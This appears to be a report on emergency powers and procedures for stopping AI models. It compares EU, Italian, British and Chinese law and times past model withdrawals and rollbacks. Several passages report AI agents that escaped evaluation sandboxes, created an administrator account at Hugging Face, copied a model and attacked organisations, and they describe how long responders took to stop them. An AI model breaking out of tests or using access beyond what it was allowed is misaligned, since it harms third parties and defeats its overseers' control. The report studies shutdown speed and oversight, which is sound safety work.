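A provider could also challenge the interim power. The AI Act authorises the Commission to write procedural rules for cases that may end in a fine, but it is debatable whether an emergency ban counts as procedure. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the procedural rules merely provide for urgent cases. No court has ruled on this yet, and a company might prefer to comply and sue afterwards.

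### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first known inquiries under these powers have moved slowly. In October it asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic for information about agents that had broken out of tests and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

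This says little about how fast the Commission would act in an emergency, because by October there was no attack left to stop.

The inquiries may still establish how far the Act reaches. It exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Stanciuc's account gives the opposing theory that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, which fits OpenAI's research model well but GPT-5.6 Sol less well, since OpenAI was already selling it. Both companies might also argue that the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, after OpenAI's breach and the summer tests in question, though the duties had already applied for a year.

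### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

A European regulator had already used data protection law to stop a chatbot much faster. On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. The Garante's president signed the order alone under an emergency rule, which required the full board to ratify it within 30 days.

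OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The order concerned only people in Italy, so a block by location was enough, and users elsewhere kept access.

On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to:

- explain to users and non-users how it processed their data
- let them object to its use in training, and ask for corrections or deletion
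- rely on consent or legitimate interest, not a contract, as its legal basis for training
- ask users' ages when the service returned

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it. The Garante allowed this before OpenAI had met all its requirements, with a public information campaign due by 15 May and a stronger age-verification system by 30 September. The staged deadlines shortened the outage but let ChatGPT return with a weak age check.

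Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around half in the first two working days of the ChatGPT block, then recovered. Interest in tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose at the same time, so evasion of the block probably contributed to the recovery. Some users would also evade an EU-wide withdrawal, though this may be harder for a company's automated agents than for a person with a web browser.

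### Britain's general emergency powers

Britain has no law specifically for switching off an AI model, so ministers would rely on general powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations without a prior vote if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes loss of life and disruption of energy, money or communications. The need must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate. The regulations can prohibit specified activities, which could presumably include running a model.

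The safeguards include strict time limits. Regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make them again, and seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. The threshold for using the power is also high, and British governments did not use it even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the House of Commons debated in January 2026, contained a more targeted power. As introduced, it brought large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let ministers give directions to regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangered national security. A minister could perhaps have used this power to make a data centre disconnect an attacking AI agent. But because the power was meant to protect computer networks, it might not have covered a model giving out instructions for a biological weapon. Neither law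 would let ministers directly control servers abroad, where many of the models used in Britain run.

### China's four phases

China has placed AI within its general system for emergencies. Its February 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases, and TC260, a national standards committee, applied them to generative AI in a guide it issued in September 2025:

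1. **Prevention and preparedness.** Providers invest in plans and resources before anything goes wrong.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** They watch continuously for trouble, preferably with automatic checks on what goes into and comes out of the model.
3. **Response and rescue.** They act quickly to deal with the emergency.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** They assess how well they responded.

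The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. A company could use the severity levels to decide in advance who may order a stop. The guide also includes a separate recovery phase, an advantage over Article 93, which has no procedure for returning a model to service. But the guide is only guidance, and the power to compel a stop comes from other sources, including China's 2023 rules on generative AI services. Those rules let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

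Zhang and colleagues find that China's current rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. They recommend requiring developers to commit in advance to safety measures for when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already works somewhat like this, with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development or release.

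These proposals mostly strengthen the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. This emphasis on prevention makes particular sense in China, where leading developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models and cannot recall them once released.

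## How fast the stops came, and what the cases share

The AI Kill Switch Act would not limit how long a stop may take, so past cases are the best guide to what companies can manage. The table divides each of the main cases into detection, decision, execution and restoration time. Time spent finding a cause counts as decision time because it falls between the first notice and the order. "None" under restoration means the correction itself brought back normal service.

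| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Up to 3 days | Up to 1 day | About 24 hours | None |
| Claude routing error, 2025 | About 24 days | 6 days | 14 days | None |
| Claude Opus 4.1 serving fault, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Claude Code, less reasoning, 2026 | Unknown | Up to 34 days | Unknown | None |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning, 2026 | Unknown | More than a week | Depended on each customer's update | None |
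| Claude Code, replies cut short, 2026 | Nearly 4 days | Immediate, according to Anthropic | Depended on each customer's update | None |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | 11.5 days | 5 hours 34 minutes | 10 days to the last known copy | Unknown |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | About 2 days | Less than 1 day | 3 hours 29 minutes to the notice, about 4 hours 40 minutes to the cut-off | About 18 days |

Some of the dates used to measure these times are debatable. This report counts the routing error as detected on 29 August 2025, when complaints jumped, although Anthropic did not open a public incident until the following week. It measures the detection time for the breach from 8 July, when agents regained internet access. Measuring from when data was first taken from Hugging Face would shorten the detection time to a little over eight days.

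### The longest interval in each case

For GPT-4o, the longest interval was either detecting the problem or deciding what to do about it, depending on whether the testers' unease before launch counts as detection. For Claude Code's lower reasoning setting, the longest interval was clearly the decision.

Detection was also the longest interval for the routing error, but it may not have been the most harmful one. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and a much larger share in the six days before the fix. Assuming steady traffic, it affected more requests in those six days than in the previous 24 if the average share was above 3.2%. For those six days, Anthropic has published only the peak, 16% in the worst hour, so outsiders can't tell which period affected more requests.

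By the table's count, detection took longest in the Hugging Face breach, followed closely by the search for copies of the model. If the count starts from the alert of 27 June instead, the decision to stop the evaluations took 22 days. There was an even earlier chance to notice, since OpenAI dates the agents' first message-board post to 12 May, two weeks before one of its teams saw the board.

The few hours between the last alert and the first stop also mattered, because on 19 July agents solved one of their test challenges at 17:34 UTC, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs. An administrator account that an agent created that afternoon stayed in place until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after the stop began.

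Hugging Face ended the attack sooner than OpenAI did. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and counts 17,613 recorded actions in the whole campaign. Hugging Face had an easier task in one respect, because it could close its own systems without knowing whose agents were inside.

Fable 5 is the only case in the table where restoration clearly took longest. For customers, the stop itself was the main disruption.

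### Smaller withdrawals

Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot aimed at young adults, in March 2016. Users provoked it into posting racist messages, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours, according to BBC's *Tay*. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, it accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and the bot posted about drugs before Microsoft shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations deliberately in July 2026, but both companies had stopped their systems quickly and then failed to control their return.

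Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, its science model, after three days in November 2022. Users had shown it producing fluent but false scientific text. Meta left the model's weights available to download.

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it drew racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. The rest of Gemini stayed available. *Ship It, Then Apologize* (Shah, 2026) says the repair took months because the fault pointed to a deeper problem than a simple bug.

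In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI turned off the bot's text replies. The company said that a change to the code around the model had been live for 16 hours and had caused the posts, and that the underlying language model was not the cause.

The following month, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. The removal was planned, but many users were attached to the old model and objected. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for API customers, so it could restore access without rebuilding anything.

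In May 2026 users complained that GPT-5.5 had become worse in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026), a news article based largely on social media posts, gives the sequence. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, acknowledged the reports on 15 May. The next day he announced that the team had found and fixed two problems that could explain a decline over roughly 48 hours. Six hours later he confirmed that the service had recovered. This was one of the fastest corrections, but OpenAI published no postmortem, so it isn't clear which layer had failed or how the team found the faults.

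GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026, doesn't belong on this list because customers never had it.

A smaller stop did affect a live service that autumn. On 16 November, Claude began failing to join new calls in Claude Meetings, a test product. Anthropic paused the feature that adds Claude to calls automatically and told customers that calls in progress were unaffected (Anthropic, 2026). The feature was still off almost two hours after the company announced the pause.

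### What the speed depended on

How quickly a company acted seems to have depended most on how easy the fault was to see. One screenshot was enough to show what was wrong with Tay, Grok or the flattering GPT-4o, and each company acted within hours or days. The routing error and Claude Code's lost reasoning were much harder to recognise, because a single bad reply could have been an ordinary mistake.

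Other problems can also hide a decline. InfoQ reported that Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, said the company had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August 2025. Users who were already seeing errors and delays might not have noticed a separate drop in quality. Editor J describes something similar in May 2026, when Anthropic logged higher error rates for Opus 4.7 on four days in less than two weeks while users were complaining about its answers.

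Problems that users can see aren't always corrected quickly, though. Users noticed Claude Code's lower reasoning setting soon after the change, but Anthropic kept it for 34 days because it still thought the trade-off was reasonable.

Better code review might catch some hidden faults before release. After the lost-reasoning bug, Anthropic ran its review tool on the original code changes, with the other code needed for context. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. But the engineers already knew which changes to test, and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the tool would raise on ordinary work.

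The layer at fault did not reliably predict the total time. The Opus 4.1 fault and the routing error were both in the serving software, but the first lasted 56.5 hours, according to the notice Willison quoted, and the second took 44 days to clear from every platform. The three harness faults lasted between four and 34 days. The layer did affect execution, because Anthropic could change its own servers directly but needed customers to update Claude Code.

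Having an earlier version ready mainly helped restore service. It let OpenAI quickly reverse GPT-4o's removal in August 2025, and it gave Fable users Opus 4.8 to fall back on. It helped much less with detecting problems, since OpenAI had an older GPT-4o available throughout the April episode but still took three days to recognise that it needed it.

The effect of clear authority is the hardest to judge, because companies rarely identify who gave the order. Authority alone was not enough in two cases. OpenAI's on-call staff considered stopping the evaluation on 27 June and advised against it. Nobody disputed Anthropic's right to change its own default setting. With Fable 5, officials spent hours asking Anthropic to act before they used a legal power. Clearer authority might have saved most of those hours, but customers would still have waited about 18 days for the model.

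Anthropic has since promised faster action on jailbreaks in its account of Fable 5's return. It said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, which should help it detect jailbreaks sooner. It also said it would begin temporary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. Confirming severity could still cause the same delay as in June, when the company and the government disagreed about it.

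### Kinds of stop

A change to the system prompt was the quickest way to reduce the harm from GPT-4o, though it was only a partial remedy.

Adding a filter can be just as quick if the filter already exists. For Fable 5, Anthropic had to train a new classifier, and the government lifted its controls only after 18 days. That period also included negotiations and testing, so training the classifier may have taken less time. Still, a company that plans to rely on filters in an emergency needs to build most of them beforehand.

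Switching off one feature disrupted other uses the least. Google could stop Gemini from generating images of people for months because customers could still use the rest of Gemini. This only works if the fault is confined to a feature that can be turned off separately. The fault that made Claude Code lose its reasoning affected whatever the agent was working on, so customers couldn't avoid it by avoiding one feature.

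Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in under five hours, while OpenAI needed about a day to roll GPT-4o back to an earlier version. A company can withdraw a model mainly by refusing requests for it, but to revert one it has to load the old version onto many servers while people are still using the service. GPT-4o's users had a working assistant throughout the rollback, though, while Fable 5's users had to switch models or wait.

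OpenAI's research model is an exception to that pattern. Withdrawing it took ten days because the company had to find the copies first.

### Who gave the order

OpenAI's incident responders made the first stop 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. The Commerce Department acted less than a day after Amazon's call. The decisions about GPT-4o and Claude Code's reasoning setting, which belonged to the companies' product side, took between a day and several weeks.

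Product managers are probably slow partly because they want to keep customers. Shah argues that companies gain more from releasing first than they lose from pulling back, since other people bear most of the loss. But the cases also differed greatly in danger. A company has to respond within hours to an intruder with administrator access, but it can reasonably spend a few days finding out whether customers dislike a new default.

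The most useful comparison is between the June and July alerts at OpenAI, both handled by incident staff. They let the evaluation run after the first alert but stopped it within hours of the second, when they had signs of unusual account activity on the server. This suggests that the decision to stop depends as much on the evidence staff have as on their rank or job.

Anthropic thought the government's order was wrong and publicly disputed the danger, but it still withdrew the model the same evening. In the other cases in the table, the company that had to carry out the stop also decided whether one was necessary, so those cases don't show how quickly it would have obeyed someone else.

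### Limits of the evidence

Six of the eight rows in the table concern Anthropic, and the other two concern OpenAI. Several rows also share a cause or a period, so the eight cases are not independent. The smaller withdrawals include other companies, but few exact times are available for them.

Most of the timings come from the company that had the fault. A company knows its own systems best, but it also chooses which events to include and how to describe them. In its report on the breach, OpenAI wrote that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Axios concluded from the same report that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs. METR's outside review can't settle which account is right, because the review's agreed scope didn't cover OpenAI's response.

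Early notices are particularly unreliable about when a fault ended. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic's incident page listed the token-ranking fault as resolved and gave 5 September as its last day. Three days later, the company found that the fault had also affected Opus 3, so the end date in the first notice was a week too early.

The Fable 5 times have a different weakness, which is that they come from notices that don't record when the last request went through. IsDown's copies show when Anthropic posted its notice, and AWS's notice carries a similar time stamp. Later summaries can also introduce errors. Shah's essay of June 2026, for example, wrongly dates the GPT-4o rollback to "earlier this year".

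The cases are also a biased sample, because a fault that a company catches in ten minutes and reverses automatically rarely makes the news. OpenAI's rollback of o4-mini in June 2025, which followed an automated warning, got little more than an entry in the release notes. Ordinary corrections are therefore probably faster than the table suggests. But some faults may never have been noticed, and no measure of detection time can include them.

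The largest gap in the records concerns agents that were partway through a task. GitLab's record of the Fable 5 errors has no count of interrupted jobs, and the notices from Netlify and AWS (the latter as copied by IsDown) don't mention them. Anthropic's message about Claude Meetings is a rare exception, but it concerned calls, which are much easier to leave running safely than an agent that is changing a database.

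The execution times above therefore measure how long a model took to stop answering, and sorting out the work it left behind could have taken much longer. If a shop's agent stopped five hours after the stop order and the shop then spent two weeks checking half-finished refunds, the table would still show five hours.
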